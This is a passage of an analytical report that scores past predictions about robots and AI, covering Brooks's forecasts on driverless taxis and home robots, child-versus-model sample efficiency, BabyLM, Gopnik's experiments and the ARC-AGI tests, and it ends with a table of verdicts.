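| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | No lab demonstration yet |
| A robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Right, called early |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
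| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

A "no earlier than" prediction can only fail if the technology arrives too soon, so a forecaster who picks distant dates will look good for decades. Brooks holds himself to a stricter standard. He often writes that he was too optimistic even where his date was safe, and he describes his product dates for home robots as in "real danger" because progress has been so slow, although slow progress can only confirm them. Of the predictions in the table, slow progress could disprove only the one about hands, which has a "by" date of 2040.

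The two early calls look sound, though neither date has arrived. Waymo's 13 areas would have to nearly quadruple during 2027 to reach fifty cities. On care for the elderly, Brooks mentions a few laboratory demonstrations of single tasks, but he adds in July that there is no solid, repeatable demonstration of any task, whether getting someone out of bed or helping them use the toilet. He had expected governments to fund the basic research as populations aged, but they did not.

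Progress in robotic handling has come unexpectedly from suction cups, which are now very good at picking packages out of a jumbled pile, far better than any hand with jointed fingers. This is useful in warehouses but does little for tasks such as doing up buttons. In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that the dexterity of deployable robots will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

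The last two predictions are hard to score. A reader who commented on the original post pointed out that a robot only has to *seem* as attentive as a dog, which allows many shortcuts, and expected robots to offer something like a pet's company within five years. Brooks named no test that would settle their disagreement. The prediction about the six-year-old cannot be scored as it stands, because he did not say how anyone could tell that a robot had a "real idea" of its own existence. Language models already do well on many of the questions psychologists ask children about other people's beliefs, but he would be unlikely to accept a multiple-choice score as evidence.

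### Does a taxi with remote helpers count as driverless?

Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. He still leaves the prediction open, mainly because people help the cars.

Brooks describes three groups of people who help self-driving cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote workers look through the car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers find jobs on an app called Honk and earn around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks argues that everyone who promised self-driving cars in 2018 meant cars that needed none of this help.

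Brooks also describes an incident on his own street, a steep hill in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside his house when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked toward the car until it backed up. It tried to pass twice more, then stopped for a while, turned partway round, paused, and drove back up the hill. He infers that the car had requested help and that a person had guided it. He says a human driver would have seen the problem and turned round at once.

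The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its remote workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". They give advice, and the car's software determines how to act on it. Only a special US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car.

The staffing figures support Waymo on this point. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, too few to drive its 3,000 cars, which covered more than four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, or about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works. Brooks writes that people believe the cars ask for help every few miles. At one request every five miles, each agent would get 68 an hour, which is feasible only if most requests take a few seconds.

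Remote staff may still matter a good deal to a car's safety. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven companies about these staff, calls their role "important and little-understood". All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office thinks a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo casts doubt on this. If a car follows bad advice, the adviser is making some of the driving decisions. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that the replies came late. Reimer agrees with Brooks about the word and calls the service "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

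Under this report's rules, the verdict depends on what Brooks wrote in 2018, when he did not mention remote helpers. In his note beside the prediction, he explained that the service should do "what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today". He first raised human helpers in his scorecard of January 2024, after the rival company Cruise had admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time. He is also inconsistent about them. For the prediction about fifty cities, he now accepts "Waymo style services" with remote operators because he says the world has changed. That prediction still holds with the concession, but if he made the same concession about door-to-door taxis, the verdict would probably go against him.

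Two other conditions in the 2018 post support Brooks's case more strongly. One is that passengers can choose any pick-up and drop-off point. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, and complains that the car chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house. The other is profit. He wrote that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the true test would be whether the owners were making money. At the start of 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, soon after it had raised $5.6 billion to expand. Revenue on that scale does not show that Waymo makes a profit.

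Brooks's prediction holds for now as a claim about a profitable taxi company that will stop at any door, but machines were driving passengers around a big city with nobody at the wheel about eight years earlier than he predicted. The use of remote helpers is a weak reason for defending the prediction, except that they cost money, and Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether these companies make a profit.

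### Robots in ordinary homes

In July 2026 Brooks wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot that can get around just about any home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He described the videos from companies that build humanoid robots as "humanoid theater", filmed on what amount to movie sets with wide clear floors and no people. He knows the problem well, since one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and has to persuade investors who would rather fund humanoids.

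Brooks points out that by age four, a child can walk into a strange house, climb the stairs, open a door with an unfamiliar type of handle, and close it again. Four-legged robots have climbed stairs for years. Brooks excludes the small ones because their fast-moving legs are unsafe near children and because they can't do anything useful once they get there. His 2018 prediction included neither condition. But nobody seems to have taken such a robot through a large sample of cluttered homes, so he was right that the laboratory demonstration would not come before 2026, even without the extra conditions.

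Most companies working on home robots have concentrated on chores, which are a different problem from getting around. Laundry is the most popular chore, and AI researchers have also made forecasts about it in surveys. In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded fifty towels it had not seen before, taking about 25 minutes per towel. Robots that learn from human demonstrations are now much faster and can also fold shirts and trousers.

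The best evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco that trains neural networks to control many kinds of robot. In April 2025 it put wheeled robots with two arms into homes where they had not been trained and told them to tidy up. The robots put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket, though they often made mistakes. After training in about a hundred places, the network did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. In November 2025 a newer version folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

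A month later the company tried a set of challenges that Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, had published as an Olympics for humanoid robots. Holson thinks any eight-year-old could do them. The tasks included going through a door with a lever handle, turning a sock the right way out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. After a few hours of demonstrations for each task, the robot succeeded in 52% of its attempts. It could not try the hardest laundry event, a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

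| Company and date | Task | Who controlled the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, April 2025 | Tidying kitchens and bedrooms in unseen homes | The network | Partial success, with frequent mistakes |
| 1X, October 2025 | Fetching water, loading a dishwasher | A remote operator | Five minutes to load three items |
| Physical Intelligence, November 2025 | Folding unfamiliar laundry in an unseen home | The network | Over two hours without interruption |
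| Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Holson's challenges | The network | 52% of attempts |
| Figure, January 2026 | Emptying and refilling a dishwasher | The network | One four-minute video, no success rate |

The humanoid companies publish less. Figure's video shows a robot walking around a full-sized kitchen, unloading and reloading a dishwasher without human help. At one point it closes a drawer with its hip. Brooks had complained at the start of that month that nobody had shown a humanoid using its body along with its hands, as people do when they carry things, and the video showed at least some of this. But a company can film many attempts and publish the best one, and a single video does not show how often the robot fails.

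1X began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO robot in October 2025. When a columnist from *The Wall Street Journal* tried it out, a person wearing a headset in another room controlled everything it did. The company plans to let customers book a remote operator for chores the robot can't yet do alone, and argues that this is also how the robot will learn. Waymo also uses remote helpers, but they give its cars occasional advice, whereas a NEO operator moves the robot's arms, so a chore done this way should not count as a success for the machine.

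### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said in interviews since about 2007 that he doubts a robot will ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. People now use this task as a test of general intelligence. The robot has to find the coffee, the machine, a mug and the water, and work out which buttons to press.

Robots have done parts of this. In January 2024 Figure showed a robot putting a pod into a coffee machine and pressing the button, after ten hours of training on videos of people doing it. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso drinks on a professional machine for 13 hours. Both robots had trained on the machine they used, and neither had to search for mugs. The remaining part is making coffee in an unfamiliar house. Robots have tidied bedrooms they had never seen, which suggests that this is within reach. But no company appears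 to have published a full attempt with a count of successes and failures, so Wozniak's claim still stands after almost twenty years.

### Why hands and legs have lagged

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) emphasizes touch most in explaining why robots lack human dexterity. It describes two videos from Roland Johansson's touch laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the experimenters have numbed her fingertips, and she fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and no robot hand has anything similar.

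Readers raised several objections with Brooks. One mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. Another reader recalled that sceptics used to say a machine could never master language without experiencing the things words refer to. Language models had done so anyway, and the reader suggested that enough video might similarly teach machines to handle objects.

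Brooks answers that learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text because engineers first put the data into a suitable form, often one that imitates human hearing or sight. He says nobody knows how to record, store and replay touch in a similar way. His claim about prepared data seems too strong, at least for pictures. Since about 2020, many vision networks have dropped the special design he has in mind, and they learn very well without it. His argument is stronger when he says that a video doesn't show how hard someone is squeezing.

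The companies may agree with him more than he expected. Two weeks after he criticised Figure for relying on video alone, it announced a hand whose fingertips could detect a weight of three grams. Folding laundry, however, hardly requires a sense of touch. Holson notes that a robot can fold a towel by pinching and letting go, that an error of one to three centimetres does no harm, and that a camera can show whether the grip has worked. This helps explain why so many demonstrations involve laundry, and why success with it may not carry over to handling buttons or matches.

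A second difficulty is the shortage of movement data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable collection exists of hand movements recorded with their forces. To collect movement data, Tesla has workers do chores while wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with cameras. Sunday, a start-up in California, gives people gloves shaped like its robot's hands, and said in November 2025 that it had about ten million recordings from more than 500 homes. A group at MIT led by Pulkit Agrawal attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's hand, so that the person moves both together and feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks considers the MIT work a step beyond video, but still far from capturing what a human hand feels.

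He also doubts that the robots are learning the right thing. Most learn which movement to make in response to what their sensors currently detect, while a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. The Physical Intelligence system from April 2025 partly meets this objection, because it first chooses a next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then works out the movements.

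Mistakes also do more harm in a kitchen than on a screen, because a robot that breaks a glass can't simply try again, as a language model can after a bad sentence. Long chores also leave more room for mistakes. A robot that gets each action right 95% of the time will finish a chore of twenty actions without an error only about 36% of the time, unless it can notice mistakes and correct them. Developers can start with chores where mistakes do little harm, which is another reason to start with laundry. They can also let robots practise and learn from their own failures. Physical Intelligence did this with the system that made the espresso, and reported that it roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

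Finally, a walking robot is dangerous to stand next to. Most humanoids keep their balance by using powerful motors to correct every wobble, so a robot that trips has a lot of energy in its legs and may hit whatever is nearby. Larger robots are much more dangerous, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and, Brooks calculates, needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

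Manufacturers have begun to build lighter robots, but Brooks objects that a light robot can't support an old person who is about to fall, and care of the elderly is one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoids. Wheels would help, but a robot on wheels can't climb stairs. In the comments on Brooks's essay, someone writing on behalf of Agility Robotics, which makes a walking warehouse robot, said that factories can keep the robots in separate areas for now, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for an industrial robot that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks replied, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." The estimate was made in the autumn of 2025, so it has about a year left to run.

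LeCun has said for years that any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks, and that no machine understands the physical world as well as a house cat. He used both examples again in a post in July 2026. Like Moravec's sentence, these comparisons are not forecasts, so this report gives them no verdict. Six months before that post, Figure's robot had filled a dishwasher, but only after its makers had trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, whereas LeCun's ten-year-old just needs someone to explain where the plates go.

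## Can machines learn from as little experience as a child?

The dishwasher comparison is about how much experience each learner needed. It suggests that machines need far more experience than a child does, whatever they are learning to do, and no benchmark score can refute that claim by itself. Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill.

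### Words heard and words read

The gap in experience is widest for language. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, when they have already mastered a native language. In a November 2026 interview, LeCun said that a typical large language model takes in about 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token counts as a word, that is about 200,000 times the child's maximum of 100 million.

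The ratio of a model's training words to the words a person has heard is even larger for a toddler. Stanford psychologist Michael Frank, quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), says that children start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, which puts the ratio between about 700,000 and 2 million. Frank adds that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million words.

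Published ratios of a model's language exposure to a child's vary with the age of the model. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a 2023 contest, says models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much language as children. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) says a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would take 92,000 years. If a person takes in 100 million words every 13 years, that is about 700 billion words, and 20 trillion words would take 2.6 million years.

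The ratio grew because developers use nearly all the text they can get, not because models became worse learners. More text makes a better model, and that model can also answer questions about tax law and write in dozens of languages. Measuring sample efficiency requires fixing either the skill or the experience and comparing the other.

### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun argues that counting words misses most of what a child takes in. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, sets out his calculation:

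1. A large model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. This works out at 11 hours a day.
3. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain.
4. Multiplying the last two figures gives about 115 terabytes.

By the age of four, a child has received about as much data through the eyes alone as a large model receives from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. This claim will be hard to score because he named no test for "human-level" and the leading models now learn from images too. He also has a stake in the answer, since the company he left Meta to start has raised about $1 billion, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

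Comparisons of how much data children and language models learn from depend heavily on the estimated rate at which the optic nerves carry data. In a March 2024 post, LeCun put this rate at 20 megabytes a second and concluded that a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models. He has since cut that estimate to a tenth, and the models have learned from more text, so the two totals are now about equal.

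Even with that uncertainty, the calculation shows that a child who knows that cups fall and balls roll learned this from thousands of hours of experience, not from a little, as people often assume. Very little of that experience is in text.

But a byte of vision and a byte of text are not equally informative. A baby who stares at the ceiling for a minute receives 120 megabytes by this count and learns almost nothing new from them. The retina discards much of what it detects, since more than 100 million light-sensitive cells in each eye feed about a million nerve fibres, but one second in a quiet room still looks much like the next. Young eyes also deliver less information than adult ones. Mohapatra (2026), in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, passed images through filters that imitate immature senses. At the newborn stage, what the small network behind the filters learned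 did not reveal where a toy was, though a network trained directly on the same filtered images did moderately well.

The calculation also explains less about language than about physics. Mueller and colleagues point out that blind children, who get none of the 115 terabytes, learn to speak largely without trouble.

The comparison also omits evolution. In MIT's *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says that today's AI can start out very dumb and become very smart, whereas "Humans are intelligent from the start." This head start is hard to measure in bytes. The human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, a tiny amount beside 115 terabytes, but hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped its contents.

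Some machines learn from far less video than LeCun's total. One version of V-JEPA did well on IntPhys after training on 128 hours of footage, which is less than two weeks of a small child's waking life, though the model trained on the same footage many times.

### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest that limits how much text language models can train on and compares their language skills. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a harder version. The organisers supply text that includes transcripts of people talking to children, film subtitles, children's stories and an encyclopedia in simple English.

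The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined two standard training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. One of the contest's tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, and checks whether a model gives the correct one a higher probability. GPT-BERT did so 86.1% of the time after training on 100 million words, about 2.5 points below the human score. After training on 10 million words, roughly what a talkative household produces in a year, it scored 81.2%. This doesn't contradict Frank, because choosing between two sentences is much easier than producing one, but a model can evidently learn most of the grammar on this test from about as many words as a child hears.

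The models did less well on everyday knowledge. In one test, they had to choose which of two statements made sense in context. Guessing would score 50%, GPT-BERT scored 58.4%, and most entries were near chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain such knowledge, or that current designs pick up grammar more readily than facts about the world. LeCun would say that children get this knowledge through their senses. The organisers gave teams a version of the training set with 2.9 million captioned pictures, but no team that used pictures beat the organisers' own models, the best of which scored 52.7% on everyday knowledge.

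Other ideas borrowed from childhood have done little better. The most popular, giving a model easy material before hard material, has not produced high scores. In 2024, entries that built in ideas from linguistics did significantly worse than the rest. Ordinary engineering, such as new model designs, new training exercises and better-chosen text, did help.

Repetition also helped, which makes the models harder to compare with children. Winning models had trained on the same text many times, so for 2025 the organisers limited entrants to the equivalent of ten passes. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, call dozens or hundreds of repetitions "developmentally implausible". Even with the limit, some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar, though not on broader tests of understanding. A separate study at the same workshop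 found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

Wilcox (2025) similarly concludes from the first contest that models can form robust generalisations about language from as many words as a child encounters, but do not yet learn them in a way that a child plausibly could. The claim that neural networks could not learn grammar from 100 million words was wrong, or very nearly so, but the claim that they cannot learn a 13-year-old's whole command of language from that much text still stands.

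### One child's eyes and ears

BabyLM's text comes from thousands of speakers and writers and is already divided into words. A team at New York University came closer to real life by using video from a head camera that a boy called Sam wore now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months. *This baby with a head camera helped teach AI how kids learn* introduced the work to general readers when the study appeared in *Science* in early 2024.

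Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of this video, which covered about 1% of Sam's waking life and contained roughly a quarter of a million spoken words. The network learned to match each still image with what someone was saying at that moment, and to tell these pairs from mismatched ones. Given a word, such as "ball", and four pictures, it picked the right picture about 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on 400 million captioned images scored about 67% on the same test.

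That gap is small for such a large difference in experience. But the test pictures came from Sam's own surroundings, and the network did much worse with clean pictures of unfamiliar objects. It also received speech as written transcripts, so it never had to find words in a stream of sound. The words were mostly names of visible things, which are easier to learn.

In August 2026, news sites reported that babies still learn language far better than AI. The reports go back to a feature in *MIT Technology Review* on August 24, for which the magazine interviewed several experts, including Frank. Some sites presented the claim as a new finding. For example, the headline of IT之家's *研究发现婴儿语言学习能力远胜AI聊天机器人，学习效率也大幅领先* (2026) begins with the Chinese for "Study finds". The newest study behind the feature, *The Richness of Experience* by Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), points in almost the opposite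 direction. They posted it in March, and *Science* had published it by early November, as Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported for a Russian science site in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*.

Raviv and colleagues put cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families and recorded 12 to 14 hours a day, for up to about a thousand days. For eight of the children, they trained a separate network on the speech around that child, which came to between 6 and 27 million words. Each network started with no knowledge of language and processed the speech in the order it was recorded, one day at a time. One part of the network learned to cut the sound into units of 20 milliseconds, and a second part learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds in at least 15 places.

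For a child referred to as Coral, the network had separate units for 38 of the 39 English speech sounds by about 15 months of simulated age, and it learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist by 24 months. With 30% of each day's speech, it learned only 80 of the checklist words, and with 10% it learned none. So 61 hours would have been far too little for this method, which had to identify words in the speech without being given them.

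Across the eight children, the networks' vocabulary curves differed from the children's by 22 days on average. Raviv and colleagues had set several of each network's controls using the same child's vocabulary record, which makes the match less impressive. For example, they fitted the control that determined when word learning took off to the age at which that child knew half the checklist. The networks also had advantages that no baby has, because the researchers turned the recordings into text and then into artificial speech in eight female voices, with no background noise. Finally, a network can predict the sound of "spoon" without connecting the word to the object.

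The networks learned very little from a single pass through each day's speech. They needed 25 to 30 exposures a day, mostly replays of recent speech. The researchers compare this to the way sleeping brains replay the day. Eight hours of speech becomes at least 200 hours of training, which Charpentier and colleagues would presumably find implausible for a child, though nobody knows how much replay a baby's brain does. But even 30 passes over 27 million words comes to only 810 million words, about 1/25,000 of 20 trillion.

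### Gopnik's explorers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the amount of experience matters less than how a learner gets it. Children experiment, while language models pass on what people have already found out. Gopnik calls these models a "cultural technology", like writing, printing and libraries, and says that asking whether one is intelligent is like asking whether a library is. She has compared AI with small children for years. *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, an essay in Smithsonian Magazine, argued that the most sophisticated systems were far from solving problems that four-year-olds find easy.

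Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, makes the case through three stories, about a golem, a digital child and a pot of stone soup. In the stone soup folk tale, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, then get the villagers to add the ingredients that give it flavour. Gopnik has used the tale before to argue that AI's cleverness comes mainly from the people who wrote its training text and corrected its answers.

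*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, a 2023 paper by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, includes a task in which someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot works because its round base can be traced. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, adults about 95%, GPT-4 about 76%, and an older OpenAI model under 10%. When asked only which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 did nearly as well as people.

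Gopnik's other main evidence comes from a box that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are on top. In a 2014 study with Christopher Lucas and others, preschoolers who saw evidence that the box needed two particular blocks together accepted this more quickly than adults, who tended to stick with the more common idea that one block is enough. Kosoy and colleagues later built an on-screen version that children could work out by playing with it. Language models struggled to find the rule even when the researchers gave them descriptions of what the children had seen.

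The results with teapots don't look like evidence of a fixed limit. GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children, and far ahead of a model the same company had released a few months earlier. Yiu and colleagues were not claiming that models would never be able to do these things, since the paper's subtitle includes the qualifier "(Yet)".

Others have answered that machines can explore as well. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that a virtual robot learned language twice as fast after researchers in Okinawa gave it a form of curiosity. Machines are also no longer limited to passing on what people have found. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain four-by-four tables of numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than a method from 1969. AI systems have since gone well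 beyond that in mathematics.

A narrower version of Gopnik's argument still holds. People gave AlphaEvolve its problem and a program that checked each answer, whereas nobody tells a toddler to put a spoon into the video recorder and see what happens. Neither the teapot nor the box tests the harder question of whether machines can choose for themselves what is worth finding out.

### The ARC tests

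Three puzzle tests provide the best dated record of machines learning something new. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first in November 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper argues that skill at any one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a machine enough practice. It proposes measuring how efficiently a learner turns experience into new skills.

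Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows about three pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In each pair, a rule such as "fill every closed shape with yellow" turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to find the rule, which is different for every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. Solvers should need only the knowledge that psychologists think small children have about objects, simple counting and basic geometry.

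ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. These are rather like Gopnik's box, in that the player knows which actions are available but has to try them to find out what they do and what counts as winning.

| Test | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average | 21%, winner of the 2020 contest | 76%, or 88% with more computation, OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
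| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | About 60% on average | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 42% of attempts at the public games succeeded | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 79%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

The November results come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Fable's score, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes Astra's from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Both ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from the standard setup. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, eight months after the best models had scored under 1%.

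ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each game. The foundation brought 458 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and let each person try a game only once. On the 25 games it has published, people made 342 attempts and won 145 times, which is where the 42% comes from. All 10 people who tried the easiest game beat it, but only 2 of 14 beat one of the hardest.

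AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on how many actions the player uses, so they are not directly comparable with that 42%. A score of 100% means beating every level of every game at least as efficiently as the median person. ARC Prize originally compared players with the second-best person on each level, and says that switching to the median raised scores by half a percentage point. That is far too little to explain a rise of 70 points or more, although the effect could be larger for strong players.

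Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the first ARC test, which was a fair description at the time. In 2024, he was still arguing that making language models larger would not be enough to solve it. When o3 did well on the test that December, he accepted that it could adapt to new tasks, but he thought it did so by searching through many lines of reasoning, which made it more than a larger language model. His claim about size alone may therefore still be right, but it supports sceptics less now that a machine has done well on the test.

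### Fast learning after slow training

Within a game, the best models now learn in about as few moves as adults do. They get the same information as adults, and wasted moves lower their scores. But the score excludes computation between moves, and a model may write many pages of reasoning before it presses a button. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 needed 172 times as much computation to raise its score from 76% to 88%.

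The score also doesn't measure how much experience a system had before the game. OpenAI had trained the o3 model on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize has now published 25 of its games along with recordings of people playing them, and any company can build thousands of similar games for practice. By Chollet's own definition, a learner is less intelligent if it needed more earlier experience to reach the same skill, so a high ARC score is not enough to measure intelligence.

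People also bring earlier experience to the test. The testers in San Francisco had spent years using phones and playing games, and ARC Prize published no separate results for children. One can reasonably compare a model's training with evolution and upbringing combined, and its play during the test with what a person learns in an afternoon. On that view, models have caught up with people at learning during the test, after training on far more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

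A few researchers have tried to do without earlier training. In 2025, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu presented CompressARC, a very small network that starts untrained on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and took about twenty minutes on each. That score roughly equals the winning score of 2020 and is far below the human average, but it shows that machines can learn some new rules from three examples with no earlier training.

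Language models seem to need a lot of training text before they can learn from a few examples. The organisers of BabyLM wanted to test entries by putting a few examples in the prompt, but dropped the plan because models trained on so little text could not learn from them reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the internal mechanism for this kind of learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 25 to 50 times the contest's limit. Toddlers often pick up a new word from one or two examples, long before they have heard 100 million words.

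## How have these claims fared when counted together?

Twenty of the claims about seeing, common sense, movement and learning are testable predictions that machines will never do something, or will not do it by a certain date or with a certain method. The selection, verdicts and count are this report's own, and another scorer would get somewhat different numbers.

A plus sign in the last column means that the claim had not fallen when counting stopped, which was in December 2026 for most claims, or on the date in the claim if that was earlier.

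| Year | Author | Ability | Kind | Test | Verdict | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Bar-Hillel | Choosing the right meaning of "pen" | Permanent | The toy-box passage | Fell by an excluded route, by 2024 | 64 |
| 1960 | Bar-Hillel | Translating as well as a professional | Timing, "foreseeable future" | Unedited translations | Stands | 35+ |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | Common sense from hand-written rules | Method | What a child knows | Stands | 61+ |
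| 1965 | Dreyfus | Recognising varied patterns with a digital computer | Method | Naming objects in photographs | Fell, 2015 | 50 |
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane | Turning left across traffic by written rules | Method | A complete set of rules | Stands | 22+ |
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane | Driving in traffic | Timing, no date | Public rides with nobody at the wheel | Fell, 2020 | 16 |
| 2007 | Elson and colleagues | Telling cats from dogs with existing methods | Method | The Asirra puzzle | Fell, 2008 | 1 |
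| 2007 | Wozniak | Making coffee in a strange house | Permanent | The task itself | Stands | 19+ |
| 2011 | Levesque | Working out pronouns from word statistics | Method | Matching people on Winograd pairs | Fell by an excluded route, 2019 | 8 |
| 2012 | Karpathy | Getting a visual joke without a body | Method | The Obama photograph | Fell, 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | Munroe | Spotting a bird in a photograph | Timing, five years | Any photograph | Fell, already false | 0 |
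| 2018 | Brooks | Door-to-door driverless taxis | Timing, 2032 | A viable service | Stands | 9+ |
| 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxis in 50 big US cities | Timing, 2028 | Number of cities | Stands | 9+ |
| 2018 | Brooks | Dexterous robot hands | Timing, 2030 | General availability | Stands | 9+ |
| 2018 | Brooks | Getting around almost any home | Timing, 2026 | A laboratory demonstration | Stands | 8+ |
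| 2018 | Brooks | Physical help for the elderly | Timing, 2028 | A robot that does several tasks | Stands | 9+ |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller | Adding three and five after learning only from text | Method | "Three plus five equals" | Fell by an excluded route, already false | 0 |
| 2022 | LeCun | Knowing that objects move with a table, from text alone | Method | The pushed table | Fell by an excluded route, 2024 | 3 |
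| 2024 | Chollet | Solving ARC puzzles by making language models larger | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | Stands | 2+ |
| 2025 | Brooks | Human dexterity in deployable robots | Timing, 2036 | Comparison with human hands | Stands | 1+ |

The table gives LeCun's claim three years instead of 14 months because only models trained purely on text count against it. Bender and Koller's bear example is omitted for the same reason. The table also omits the questions that Marcus, Davis and Hofstadter put to GPT-3, because they were about one model and were not forecasts.

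Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, and Levy and Murnane each have two rows, both taken from a single work. In all three cases, the broader claim has been proved wrong and the narrower one has not.

### How long does a claim last?

The nine claims that fell had lasted an average of 17 years, with a median of eight. Both figures are misleading because they leave out the eleven claims that still stand, one of which is already 61 years old. The standing claims can't simply be added to the average, because nobody knows when, or whether, they will fall.

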